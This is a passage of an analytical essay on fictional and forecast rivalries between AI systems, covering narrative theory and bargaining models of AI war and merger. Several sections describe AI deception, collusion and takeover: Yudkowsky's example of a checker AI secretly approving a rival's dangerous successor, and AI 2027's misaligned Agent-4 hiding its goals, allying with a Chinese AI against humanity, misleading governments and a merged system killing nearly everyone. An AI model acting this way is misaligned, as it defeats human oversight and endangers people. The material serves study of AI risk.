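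Nolan returned to the subject in *Westworld*, which he created with Lisa Joy. In its third season (2020), a system called Rehoboam secretly plans people's lives, and an older system, Solomon, provides a strategy for overthrowing it. Caleb, a former soldier, gains control of Rehoboam and orders it to erase itself. The season ends with riots in the cities and an android preparing her own army.

*Terminator Zero* (2024), an animated series set mostly in Tokyo in 1997, is the exception. A scientist activates an AI called Kokoro to oppose Skynet, the system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Kokoro protects Japan from the missiles but then takes over the country. Both systems are still running when the season ends, and Netflix cancelled the series with their conflict unresolved.

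In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the killer doll of the first film returns to fight AMELIA, a military robot built from her stolen design. AMELIA tries to join forces with an older and more dangerous AI, and M3GAN sacrifices her body to destroy them both. A backup of M3GAN survives, just as a backup of the Machine does in *Person of Interest*.

Three of the four stories end with the defeat of a system. The fourth, *Terminator Zero*, has no proper ending because Netflix cancelled it. It might have become a story about two AI powers learning to live with each other, or its second season might have destroyed one of them. The standoff therefore reflects Netflix's decision as much as the writers' view of AI. Similarly, if *Person of Interest* had been cancelled in 2015, it would have ended with Samaritan as the winner.

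Of these pairs, M3GAN and AMELIA come closest to differing only in owner, since they share a design. The film still makes M3GAN the heroine. The audience already knows her, as it knows JARVIS and the Machine when their challengers appear. In all three stories the familiar system or its successor beats the newcomer, whereas new versions of software usually replace old ones.

The best-known merger is also being adapted for television. Apple ordered a ten-episode series of *Neuromancer* in 2024, with Callum Turner as Case and Briana Middleton as Molly, and was filming it by the summer of 2025. Ten episodes leave far more room than a film would for the AI Neuromancer's objections to the merger, which Gibson mostly holds back until late in the book. If the series continued into the sequels, it would also have to show the merged mind breaking up again.

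## 1990s to 2020: explanations from the study of narrative

Films and television series don't often show several AI systems keeping one another in check, according to Christopher Noessel's *Untold AI* survey (2018). He covered about 120 titles, beginning with *Metropolis* (1927), and later presented the study in a conference talk, *Untold AI video* (2020). He tagged each title with its "takeaways", the messages it conveys about AI, such as "AI is evil" or "AI will want to become human". He also collected manifestos from research groups and companies and reduced them to "imperatives", the things their writers want people to do about AI, then compared these with the takeaways. Noessel admitted that reducing the manifestos to a list wasn't scientific and rested on his own interpretation.

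The takeaway "multiple AIs balance" ranked 24th of 35. Yet one of the imperatives that Noessel found nowhere on screen was that researchers should build superintelligences that balance each other, to avoid an intelligence monopoly. It seems odd that balance could be both present and missing. The likeliest explanation is that a takeaway can describe something that merely happens in a plot, whereas an imperative describes something people decide to do. Colossus and Guardian balance each other for a short time because two governments each wanted a weapon. Nobody built either of them as a check on the other. (*Terminator Zero*, in which a scientist does activate one AI to oppose another, came out six years after the survey.)

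Noessel also gave awards to the ten titles that best matched the science. A title earned one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth", and he multiplied the total by its critics' rating on Rotten Tomatoes. A series with eight matches, one myth and a 90% rating would score (8 − 5) × 0.9 = 2.7. *Person of Interest*, a duel, came first, *Alien* second and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a merger, third. Their ranks reflect how far they raised the experts' concerns and how well critics rated them, not whether their endings were plausible.

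The award for *Colossus* praises the film for showing that several AIs can balance each other "at least for a while", although its two machines merge. Noessel tagged stories by message, not by ending, so his figures can't be used to work out what share of stories end in a duel or a merger.

Noessel suggested that some subjects rarely reach the screen because designing and building things is slow, repetitive and not much to look at until nearly finished. To encourage writers, he offered story ideas for the missing imperatives. In one, an AI Sherlock Holmes secretly creates an AI Moriarty for job security. In another, the AIs on five colony ships develop differently, and only one ship's passengers survive. In a third, superintelligences escape from government servers and fight over the world. The rival AIs in these stories still mostly fought or died out.

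### Abbott and the missing controller

In a 2008 article, the literary scholar H. Porter Abbott offered a more general explanation. He argued that stories are bad at representing emergent behavior, though he wasn't writing about AI. Scherr's *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* (2016) sets out the reasoning in detail.

Abbott starts from the claim that people are naturally inclined to understand events in time as stories. A story usually connects what happens to somebody who did it, and often to that person's reasons. In an ant colony, each ant follows a few simple rules and reacts to whatever is nearby, and the colony as a whole does something complicated that no ant intended. A storyteller who follows the ants has far too much material, because the cause is spread over thousands of equally important individuals, while one who follows the colony can describe a clear pattern but has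 no character producing it. The process that turns the ants' behavior into the colony's falls between these two levels, in what Abbott calls a "narrative blank".

People then fill the blank with a controller. Abbott calls the result "the narrative of centralized control", a story in which a guiding entity directs the crowd. In *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative*, McAllister (2020) gives intelligent design as an example, because it adds a planner to evolution, which has none.

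This would affect a story about AI. Suppose ten thousand trading programs react to one another's sales until the market crashes, though none was trying to cause a crash. A thriller writer would be strongly tempted to have one AI cause it on purpose, as Samaritan does when it attacks the stock market in *Person of Interest*. Similarly, in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", a late canal and an underperforming mine look like unrelated failures until Susan Calvin explains them as parts of a single plan.

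Abbott's argument applies best to an ecosystem of AI systems with too many participants to follow. Readers could follow three corporate AIs that bargain, lie and change sides, because each has aims and acts on them, and historical novelists often write about royal courts in the same way. The argument also predicts one controller, whereas a duel needs two. It can explain why a writer would replace ten thousand systems with two or three, but not why those two or three should end up as one.

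### One thing after another

Richard Walsh, a narrative theorist at the University of York, traces the difficulty to the order of telling. Walsh and Stepney (2018) define narrative as "the semiotic articulation of linear temporal sequence" in *Narrating Complexity*, a book that grew out of conversations between literary scholars and scientists who study complex systems. That is, a narrative uses signs, such as speech, pictures or gestures, to put things one after another in time. The definition leaves out causes, characters and purposes because Walsh thinks people add these when they make or follow a story. His example is E. M. Forster's "the king died and then the queen died", which gives no cause, though readers start to suspect one, perhaps an infection or a plot.

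This is a problem whenever several things influence one another at the same time. A narrator can follow one chain of events through such a network but can't show the whole network at work. If three AIs set prices, each continuously adjusting to the other two, whichever one the narrator mentions first will seem to have started the changes. In a story about a conflict, that AI will also look like the aggressor, and the reader will wonder who is going to stop it. Unlike Abbott's problem of numbers, this one arises even with very few characters.

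Walsh (2024), in *Chance, Complexity and Narrative*, shows how the habit distorts a well-known scientific idea. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a butterfly to illustrate that two almost identical weather systems can develop very differently. People retell this as a butterfly causing a storm, as if they could trace the steps from the wings to the wind. Lorenz was comparing two states of the whole atmosphere, and the butterfly is only the difference between them.

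Walsh's main example in the same essay is "One of the Missing", Ambrose Bierce's short story about the American Civil War. A bored Confederate captain fires a cannon at some distant figures, misses, and brings a building down on a Union scout he doesn't know is there. Bierce tries hard to show how many circumstances had to coincide, going far back into the captain's past, but he can connect them only by writing as though a god had arranged them. The tone is ironic, and Walsh doesn't think Bierce believed it. Still, Bierce set out to describe many unconnected causes and ended up describing a single planner, if only as a joke.

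### How stories can show emergence anyway

The narrative theorist David Herman disagrees with Abbott. As McAllister reports, Herman accepts that stories work best at the scale of human life but thinks they can still give people access to much larger processes. A writer can rearrange time, use allegory, or describe how events might have gone differently. McAllister doesn't dispute Abbott's claim that emergence may be impossible to narrate as such, but he points out that people write narratives about it anyway, and that critics can learn more by examining how writers handle this problem in particular works than by declaring all the works failures.

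One of his examples is Christine Brooke-Rose's novel *Subscript* (1999), which covers more than four billion years of evolution in nineteen chapters. Each chapter stays with one kind of creature at one moment, starting with single cells, and the species change between chapters. Brooke-Rose restricts the grammar to suit the creature, so the opening chapter has no pronouns. No planner appears, although a "code" that stands partly for DNA links the chapters.

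A novelist could treat AI systems in the same way. One chapter might follow a program that negotiates shipping contracts, and the next, set ten years later, a program that survives by exploiting errors in those contracts. The reader would have to work out what happened in between. This would give due weight to the arrival and disappearance of systems without needing a character to explain them, as the talking cat does in *Accelerando*. It is unclear whether many people would enjoy such a novel.

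Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is far more popular and takes the opposite approach, compressing human evolution into two encounters with a black monolith. McAllister notes the resemblance to intelligent design, though he thinks the film's strangeness keeps drawing attention to how artificial the device is.

Michael Crichton's *Jurassic Park* (1990) is another popular attempt. The park's owners believe that computers let them control the dinosaurs, and they fail because they don't understand how a living system behaves. Scherr argues that the novel teaches readers something about emergence, but that its tidy ending weakens the lesson. The novel's success suggests that audiences will accept a story about a system nobody controls, at least if it also shows people escaping from physical danger.

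McAllister borrows the theorist James Phelan's distinction between narrative, in which somebody is told that something happened, and lyric, in which somebody is told that something *is*. The distinction fits AI stories especially well because duels and mergers are events, while coexistence is a condition. A writer who wants to portray coexistence must either describe it at length or find events that take place within it without ending it, as Banks did in *Excession*.

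### Leaders and seeds

Some psychological evidence suggests that people look for a controller even when nobody has asked them for a story. Resnick's *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (1996) describes work with about a dozen high-school students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students, mostly in pairs, attended eight to ten sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They used StarLogo, a programming language Resnick had developed, in which the user writes rules that thousands of simple creatures each follow at the same time.

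Two students called Ari and Fadhil (Resnick changed the names) simulated cars on a one-lane road. A car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the limit. They added a police radar trap, and a traffic jam formed behind it, as they expected. Then they removed the trap. Fadhil predicted that the traffic would spread out evenly, but jams formed anyway, and these drifted backwards while the cars in them moved forwards. Other students made the same wrong prediction. One explained, "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there." The jams formed only because the cars had started at slightly uneven distances. When Ari and Fadhil spaced them evenly, the jams disappeared.

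Frank and Ramesh wanted to know how ants gather their dead into piles. Frank suggested that a chemical could mark the place for a cemetery. When Resnick asked who would choose the place, Frank laughed and said "Maybe God?" Later he proposed that the leader of the ants could tell the others where to go, without asking whether the ants had a leader. Ramesh thought that the ants wouldn't collect bodies unless they had a place to take them. The two eventually produced a version without a fixed cemetery, after a lot of resistance.

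Resnick concluded that students at first explained patterns "by lead or by seed". They assumed either that somebody was in charge or that some feature of the surroundings, such as a broken bridge, had started the process. The first assumption closely resembles Abbott's narrative of centralized control.

A third project's result is useful for thinking about fictional rivals. A student called Callie, working with Resnick, scattered 2,000 wood chips among 1,000 simulated termites. A termite that bumped into a chip picked it up, and a termite already carrying one put it down when it bumped into another. After 20,000 steps there were 34 piles, averaging 44 chips each, though no rule specified where to build them. The number of piles could only fall, because termites sometimes emptied a pile and the rules gave them no way to start a new one.

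In a story with a fixed cast of AI systems, each duel or merger also permanently reduces the number of rivals, unless the writer introduces another. Newcomers keep arriving in an ecosystem, unlike in the story or among the termites.

Resnick, in *Decentralized Modeling and Decentralized Thinking*, suggests several sources for the habit of assuming a single designer or leader. Many orderly things, such as a watch or a field of corn planted in rows, do have a designer. Children grow up in families and schools where somebody is in charge. People also experience themselves as a single actor, even though a mind consists of many interacting parts. In an earlier project, Resnick gave children a language in which several software agents exchanged messages, and the children always put one agent in charge. One child called it "the teacher" and another "the mother".

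Scientists have the habit too. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel showed how slime-mold cells could gather into clusters without a special cell to direct them. For about a decade afterwards, other researchers kept assuming that "pacemaker" cells must give the signal.

The evidence from students is suggestive but limited. Resnick had a small group of volunteers and no comparison group, and he worked alongside them, suggesting projects and challenging their assumptions. Most of them also changed their minds. When he asked Callie whether they should tell the termites where to put the chips, she said that would be "boring", since she would know what to expect. Her answer counts against the view that decentralized processes are naturally dull. But Callie could watch her termites and change their rules, which a reader of a novel can't do.

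Younger children may be better at reasoning about distributed causes than Resnick's results suggest. Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014), in *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders’ Experiences*, interviewed eight children twice each, with lessons in between, about situations they already knew. The children reasoned this way more than the researchers had expected, but they had most trouble when interactions between individuals began to affect one another, as happens among competing AI systems.

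Grotzer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Sharona Levy and Uri Wilensky asked ten sixth graders how a class spreads out across a gym. The children tended to invent small groups, such as rows or clusters, as a step between each child and the whole class. Simmons similarly sorts the AIs of the TechnoCore into three parties.

### Comparing the explanations

None of these researchers studied how people write about rival AIs, so their work supports Abbott's account only indirectly. Several other explanations are at least as plausible, and the stories provide a rough test.

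| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized control | Scattered events turn out to have one planner | "The Evitable Conflict" | *The Invincible* |
| Need for an ending | The rivalry stops when the story does | *Person of Interest* | *Colossus* |
| Cost of a large cast | Few systems, especially in short works | "Answer" | *Person of Interest* |
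| Superpower standoff | Two matched systems with opposing governments | *Colossus* | *Neuromancer* |
| Religious or mythic doubles | Twins or opposites, one of which must fall or rejoin the other | *Neuromancer* | *Excession* |

Lem's *The Invincible* is the clearest exception to centralized control. Its cloud of metal insects has no leader, and the scientist who explains it doesn't propose one. Lem avoids Abbott's difficulty by telling the story from the point of view of the human crew, who have to work out what the cloud is. The process that produced it took place millions of years earlier, so Lem can summarise it in a theory instead of narrating it.

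The need for an ending explains much about series finales. Walsh and Stepney describe a drive towards closure in narratives of every size, because people with limited attention want to grasp events as wholes. They add that closure depends on a sense of meaning, so the events themselves can remain unsettled. Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, for example, stops just before the auction named in its title. *Excession* gets closure from the departure of the sphere and the end of an old love affair, while the Minds' politics continue. In *Colossus*, the machines merge long before the end, so Jones can't have needed the merger to finish the book.

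A treaty can also end a story, as *Colossus and the Crab* shows, but the commitment problem leaves readers wondering whether the parties will keep it. This gives duels and mergers an advantage as endings over any bargain between survivors, although a merged intelligence can also split up, as it does in Gibson's sequels.

Relationships multiply quickly in a large cast, and the difficulty of writing them explains why there are so few systems to begin with. Merging systems is the quickest way to reduce their number. Fredric Brown's "Answer" starts with the computers of ninety-six billion planets, and within a page they have become one speaker. *Excession* has room for over thirty named ships because it is a long novel. *Person of Interest* is harder to explain this way, because it had 103 episodes and never introduced a third system of comparable power. The difficulty of writing a large cast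 also can't explain why two systems should become one, since two rivals that coexist are no harder to write than two that fight.

The superpower standoff clearly shaped some stories. Jones took his two arsenals from the newspapers, and Nolan compared the second system in *Person of Interest* to the spread of the atom bomb. But *Neuromancer* appeared in 1984, during a tense period of the Cold War, and both of its AIs belong to the same family firm. Duels on screen also continued long after the Soviet Union collapsed. The standoff can explain at most how these stories begin, because it involved decades of mutual deterrence, and a writer who copied it faithfully would have ended with coexistence.

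The mythic-double explanation is the hardest to assess, because nearly any pair fits it if both opposites and copies count as doubles. Neuromancer calls Wintermute its brother, and the Machine and Samaritan are easy to see as a good god and a bad one. Colossus and Guardian don't contrast in character, but a critic could still call them twins because they are so alike. The explanation's only definite prediction is that AIs come in pairs, and the Culture's many Minds and the TechnoCore's three parties count against it.

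The most convincing account combines two of these explanations. A small cast limits the story to two or three systems, and the wish for a firm ending favours removing one of them. This reasoning has little to do with machines and would apply equally well to gunfighters, which is a good reason not to treat the duels as insights into AI. Mergers are a little different, since two gunfighters can't become one person. The nearest human equivalent may be the wedding at the end of a comedy, which joins two quarrelling families but leaves everybody alive and separate.

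This judgement rests on a small number of works, many of them famous, so it could easily be wrong. It would help to separate the explanations if somebody took Noessel's list, added novels, and recorded how many AI systems each story has and what happens to them. If the size of the cast matters most, coexistence should be much more common in long novels than in films. If the Cold War was the model, stories about two matched machines should become rarer after 1991. If the need for an ending is the main cause, rivalries should usually last until the final chapter and then stop, but those in *Colossus* and *Deus Ex* don't.

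## 1995 to 2024: would rival systems fight, merge or coexist?

Writers may choose duels and mergers for dramatic reasons, but rival AI systems could also have practical reasons to fight or merge. The most useful theory on this question comes from research on wars between states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, since a war destroys some of what both want. He treated each state as a single calculating actor, which drastically simplifies a government but may fit a computer program better.

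### Why rivals usually have a deal available

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same computers, factories and power stations, worth 1 in total. In a war, A would win everything with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would therefore do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

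In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides would accept any split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize. The width of this range is the total cost of the war. An acceptable split always exists if fighting is costly, the prize can be divided, and neither side enjoys gambling. The deal needn't be fair. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, B would expect a war to cost it more than it could gain, and might give up everything without a fight.

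On this account, a duel happens only when something stops the two sides from reaching a deal or relying on it. They may disagree about who would win, for example. Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100, with a war costing each of them $20. If both are sure of victory, each will demand at least $80, and no split can satisfy them. Sharing information may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate and the truth may be too useful to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without helping the Russians prepare. Similarly, an AI system that had found a hole in its rival's defences might be able to prove it only by revealing the hole, and the rival would then repair it.

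Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. If two AI systems each insisted on ruling the world alone, and one had a 60% chance of winning a war, they could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage. But the loser would have to step aside while it could still fight. Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, concludes that disputes over supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

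Fearon illustrates commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Threatening to retaliate doesn't help, because the victim would be dead.

An advantage for the attacker can rule out every possible deal. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B struck first, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then needs at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 not to attack, and B needs at least 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. Together they need 1.1, but the prize is worth only 1. Fearon thinks advantages this large rarely cause wars between states on their own, though smaller ones leave less room for agreement. Such large advantages might be more common between programs, if one could disable another in seconds.

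### When one side is about to fall behind

Suppose that A and B agree today on 0.6 and 0.4, but B is improving so quickly that by next year A's chance of winning a war will be only 0.1. B can then demand a new split, and A will get at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A war today would bring A 0.5, so A attacks now unless something makes today's split binding. In this simple version, A attacks whenever its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

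Fearon points out that A fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, even if it doesn't expect B ever to attack. B would gladly promise restraint, since it doesn't want a war while it is weak, but both sides know it will have a reason to break the promise later.

B could try to avoid a war by making a large enough concession today. Suppose the prize produces an income, and each year's income makes up 5% of the value of everything from that year on. If B let A have all of this year's income, A would get at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 of the total, less than half of the 0.5 it expects from a war. But if A's chance of winning fell by 0.05 a year for ten years, B could keep the peace by letting A have all the income until the decline was over. A would then receive about 0.52 of the total, slightly more than it could get by fighting. A's chance ends at 0.1 in both cases, so whether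 there is a war depends on how fast it falls.

B could also give away some of the strength it is about to gain. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals take compensating territory. Between AI systems, the obvious thing to give would be computers. But computers are a source of power as well as part of what the systems are competing for, so handing them over would strengthen the recipient in the next round of bargaining. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when it refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

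*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to countries and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one country gets close to building a superintelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI system that a rival is quickly overtaking has a motive to fight, apart from the story's need for drama. A rough example is the Machine's wish, in *Person of Interest*, to have a congressman killed while Samaritan was still offline and defenceless.

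### Building a sheriff

A merger could make today's split binding, as it could have for the two arsenals in *Colossus*. Suppose systems A and B transfer everything they control to a joint successor, whose goal combines both of theirs in agreed proportions. B's expected growth then no longer threatens A, because B has nothing of its own left to grow. The two systems have in effect built their own enforcer, an idea that also underlies several forecasting scenarios from 2025 and 2026.

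Andrew Critch worked out some of the mathematics in "Two agents building a third", a section of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He was thinking mainly of people, companies or countries that might share one powerful AI, but the two agents could also be AIs.

The simplest way to combine two goals is a weighted sum. The successor gives every possible plan a score of *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub> and chooses the one with the highest score. *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well the plan serves each side's goal, and *w* is the weight given to A's goal, between 0 and 1.

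Suppose A wants to build telescopes, B wants to plant forests, and they are competing for three pieces of land.

| Land | Value to A, for telescopes | Value to B, for forests |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 6 | 1 |
| Hills | 3 | 3 |
| Valley | 1 | 6 |

If *w* is 0.6, the desert scores 3.6 with telescopes and 0.4 with trees, so the successor builds telescopes there. By the same calculation, it builds telescopes in the hills and plants trees in the valley. A gets 9 of its possible 10 points and B gets 6. If each side would lose 1 point in a war and A would win with probability 0.6, A could expect 5 points from fighting and B could expect 3, so both do much better under the successor.

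A war's likely result also limits the weights they would accept. If *w* is above 6/7, telescopes cover all the land and B would rather fight. If it is below 1/7, trees cover all the land and A would rather fight. Between those limits, only the hills are in dispute, and the two sides have to bargain over them. They must also agree on a common scale for their values, because a system that multiplied all its values by ten would get most of the land.

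A and B could divide the land in the same way and remain separate. But next year B would have a 0.9 probability of winning a war, so it could expect 8 points from fighting and would no longer be content with 6. The successor avoids this problem because B can't later demand the hills.

### When the two sides expect different things

Critch uses a cake to explain a flaw in fixed weights. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide the cake equally or give it all to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

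If the robot gives each of them a fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. Each gets 20. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each sees a 90% chance of winning, so each values the bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that no fixed weights can produce this result.

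His solution is to let the weights change. After each observation, the machine multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, and Alice gets the cake. Critch shows that the machine has to work like this whenever the two sides have different beliefs, or it will miss bargains that both would have wanted at the start.

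Under this rule, if A predicts the world better than B, their merged successor will gradually give more weight to A's goal, and after enough surprises B's goal may hardly count. B agreed to this in advance, but an outsider would struggle to tell the result from a conquest, as with Colossus and Guardian. B would also have a strong reason to want the rule changed, so it is important that B can no longer change it.

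### What each side would have to trust

Before merging, A and B each have to find out what the other wants, and both have reasons to lie. Critch notes that a negotiator may overstate how well it would do without a deal to get a larger weight. It may also misstate its beliefs. Two programs could offer to show each other their code, whereas governments can't show each other their intentions. But a modern neural network's goals are spread over billions of numbers, and no line of code states them. A dishonest system could also show a doctored copy, while an honest one would expose all its weaknesses to its rival.

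The successor may be harder to trust than the rival. Whoever writes most of its code could hide something in it. Even if both sides are honest, they have to build a new mind that reliably pursues the goal they agreed on, and human developers haven't learned how to do that. The handover is also dangerous, because whichever system gives up its weapons first can't defend itself against the other. They could reduce that risk by transferring control in small steps, just as disarmament treaties often require weapons to be given up in stages.

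Critch lists further unsolved problems. His theorem assumes that each side already knows what the other believes, and it doesn't by itself guarantee that both would do better together than alone. It also treats the machine as separate from the world, whereas somebody could copy or simulate a real program and perhaps use this to extort concessions. He expects the parties to give up and build separate, competing machines if negotiations over a shared one become too complicated. The merger may therefore fail between rivals that have good reason to distrust each other, which is where it would be most useful.

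Bostrom describes an arrangement that requires much less trust. Agents could adopt a moral code under which followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents followed it and could check on one another, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join. He counts this as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to co-ordinate the whole society, but A and B would both still exist.

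### The case for having many systems

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but he doesn't claim that it would necessarily be good. If one state in a divided world ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, and its neighbours can overtake it and give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and it might use surveillance to stay in power forever.

In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI developers would specialise and buy from one another as other businesses do, so improvements would spread among several systems and none would get very far ahead. Trade can be worthwhile even between very unequal partners. Suppose that in a day system A can produce 12 designs or 12 proofs, while system B can produce only 2 designs or 6 proofs. A is better at both, but it still gains by giving B 4 designs for 6 proofs, because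 producing those proofs itself would mean making 6 fewer designs. B also gains, because it gets 4 designs when it could have made only 2.

Countries have traded on this principle for centuries, but A, unlike a country, could seize B's computers and run another copy of itself on them. If the computers are as good as its own, this would bring A 12 more designs a day, while trade saves it only 2. Trade therefore protects B only if seizing the computers would use up a great deal of A's resources, or if B can do something that A can't copy. Hanson's own work also gives some reason to worry about competition, since one of his models, cited by Bostrom, predicts that without a singleton, rival colonists would burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

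In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to consist of rivals. He describes a world of many AI services, each with a bounded job such as translating a text, designing a machine part or developing new services. A translation program could be far better than any human translator without having any goal beyond finishing the text it was given. It would have no reason to fight other systems over computers, and no wider goals to combine with theirs.

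Drexler also disputes the assumption that a group of rational AI agents must act like a single agent, calling the case for it "extraordinarily weak". Rational agents often miss deals that would benefit all of them, and there is no standard way to add up their goals. A customer can also ask one service to criticise another's work, which makes no sense if they are a single agent. But he grants that people could combine services into a powerful agent, or that competition could produce one by accident. Developers have since built general-purpose agents, so bounded services would probably share the world with systems that have reasons to fight.

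David Brin, a science fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, wants AI systems to compete because competitors can expose one another's mistakes and abuses. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he calls this "reciprocal accountability" and thinks it is also the best remedy for human error and oppression. It requires many different kinds of AI, competing fairly and mostly in the open. He worries most about secret projects, especially Wall Street firms' high-speed trading programs, which he describes as predatory and insatiable.

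Brin makes this argument again in *AiLIEN MINDS* (2026). He complains that the people building AI rely on clichés from humanity's "wretched" past or from "cheap sci-fi", and says the ways citizens deal with one another already give modern society the tools it needs. His last full chapter praises disputation. The proposal is attractive, but an accusation is useful only if somebody can act on it. Courts and police do this among people, and Brin's competing AIs would need an equivalent that the strongest of them couldn't ignore.

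### Whether the rivals would take each other's side

Brin and Yudkowsky both think films have misled people about AI, but they disagree about what rival systems would do. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and expects the 20 to co-operate with one another and leave humanity out. They could reason about each other's code well enough to rely on each other's commitments, which people couldn't do. In one of his examples, people set up one AI as a rival to check another's designs, but the two systems secretly agree on a joint successor. The checker approves a dangerous design because it contains a new AI that will divide everything between the two of them.

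*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds that the AIs might respect these checks among themselves and still behave towards people like a government that nobody can restrain. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that they could ally in this way without reading each other's code or using any unusual decision theory.

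Drexler disagrees, arguing in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that collusion becomes harder as systems grow more numerous and varied, especially if people limit what the systems can communicate to each other. This seems right for the bounded services he has in mind, but less certain for systems that are free to find their own ways to communicate.

Fearon's theory suggests that it is hard to have both peace between AIs and protection from their collusion. AIs that can prove their intentions and commit to promises are less likely to fight each other, but they are also better at conspiring. Colossus and Guardian, for example, avoid a duel by cooperating at their makers' expense. If AIs can't trust one another, people may be able to use one to check another, but the AIs are then more likely to fight.

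An AI that wanted allies could also choose people. With two AIs and humanity, any two could combine against the third. People would have a lot to offer at first, since they run the power stations and chip factories. But if AI systems keep improving faster than people do, humanity is in A's position in the worked example. An AI that agreed to share the world with people would have more reason each year to reopen the agreement, so people would need a way to make it binding while the AI still depended on them.

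## 2025 and 2026: forecasting scenarios that end in a merger

In April 2025 a new nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which an American and a Chinese AI design a joint successor that replaces them both. Although it reads like a thriller, it was meant as a forecast, and its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Forecasters try not to choose an ending because readers will enjoy it, as novelists can, so a merger in a forecast may owe less to drama than one in a novel.

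### How the forecasters worked

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. He and his colleagues started from the present and wrote what they thought would happen up to mid-2025, then in the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started over many times.

*AI 2027* says it was written without a particular ending in mind, which is true of the "race" ending, the first to be finished. The second, "slowdown", was written to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the kind of ending was decided in advance.

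They also drew on war games. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, which the team has run more than 30 times. It begins just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence, which may or may not follow human intentions. A few escalate to a third world war.

The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. "The fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours," his colleagues explain. The forecast therefore involves a storyteller again, although his colleagues take responsibility for the events in it.

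### Consensus-1 in the two endings

The story's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its American competitors and the Chinese company DeepCent are some months behind. In 2027 OpenBrain's system Agent-4 becomes *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, and it hides them. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence, and a committee must decide whether to carry on.

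In the race ending, development continues, and Agent-4 designs a more powerful system, Agent-5, to protect its interests. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humanity. Each warns its own country's military about the other country's terrifying new weapons, and both governments hand over factories and robots. In 2029 the governments make peace and, at the AIs' suggestion, replace both systems with Consensus-1. The new system is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

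The authors explain the merger in half a sentence, saying that the AIs didn't want to have to fight each other. The plot resembles that of *Colossus*, and the second partner fades away in much the same way. The authors describe the rebuilt Earth as Agent-4's idea of utopia. A footnote adds that the Chinese system's goals count too, but that they left out the details because "it didn't seem important". Without those details, readers can't tell whether the two AIs merged as equals or one conquered the other.

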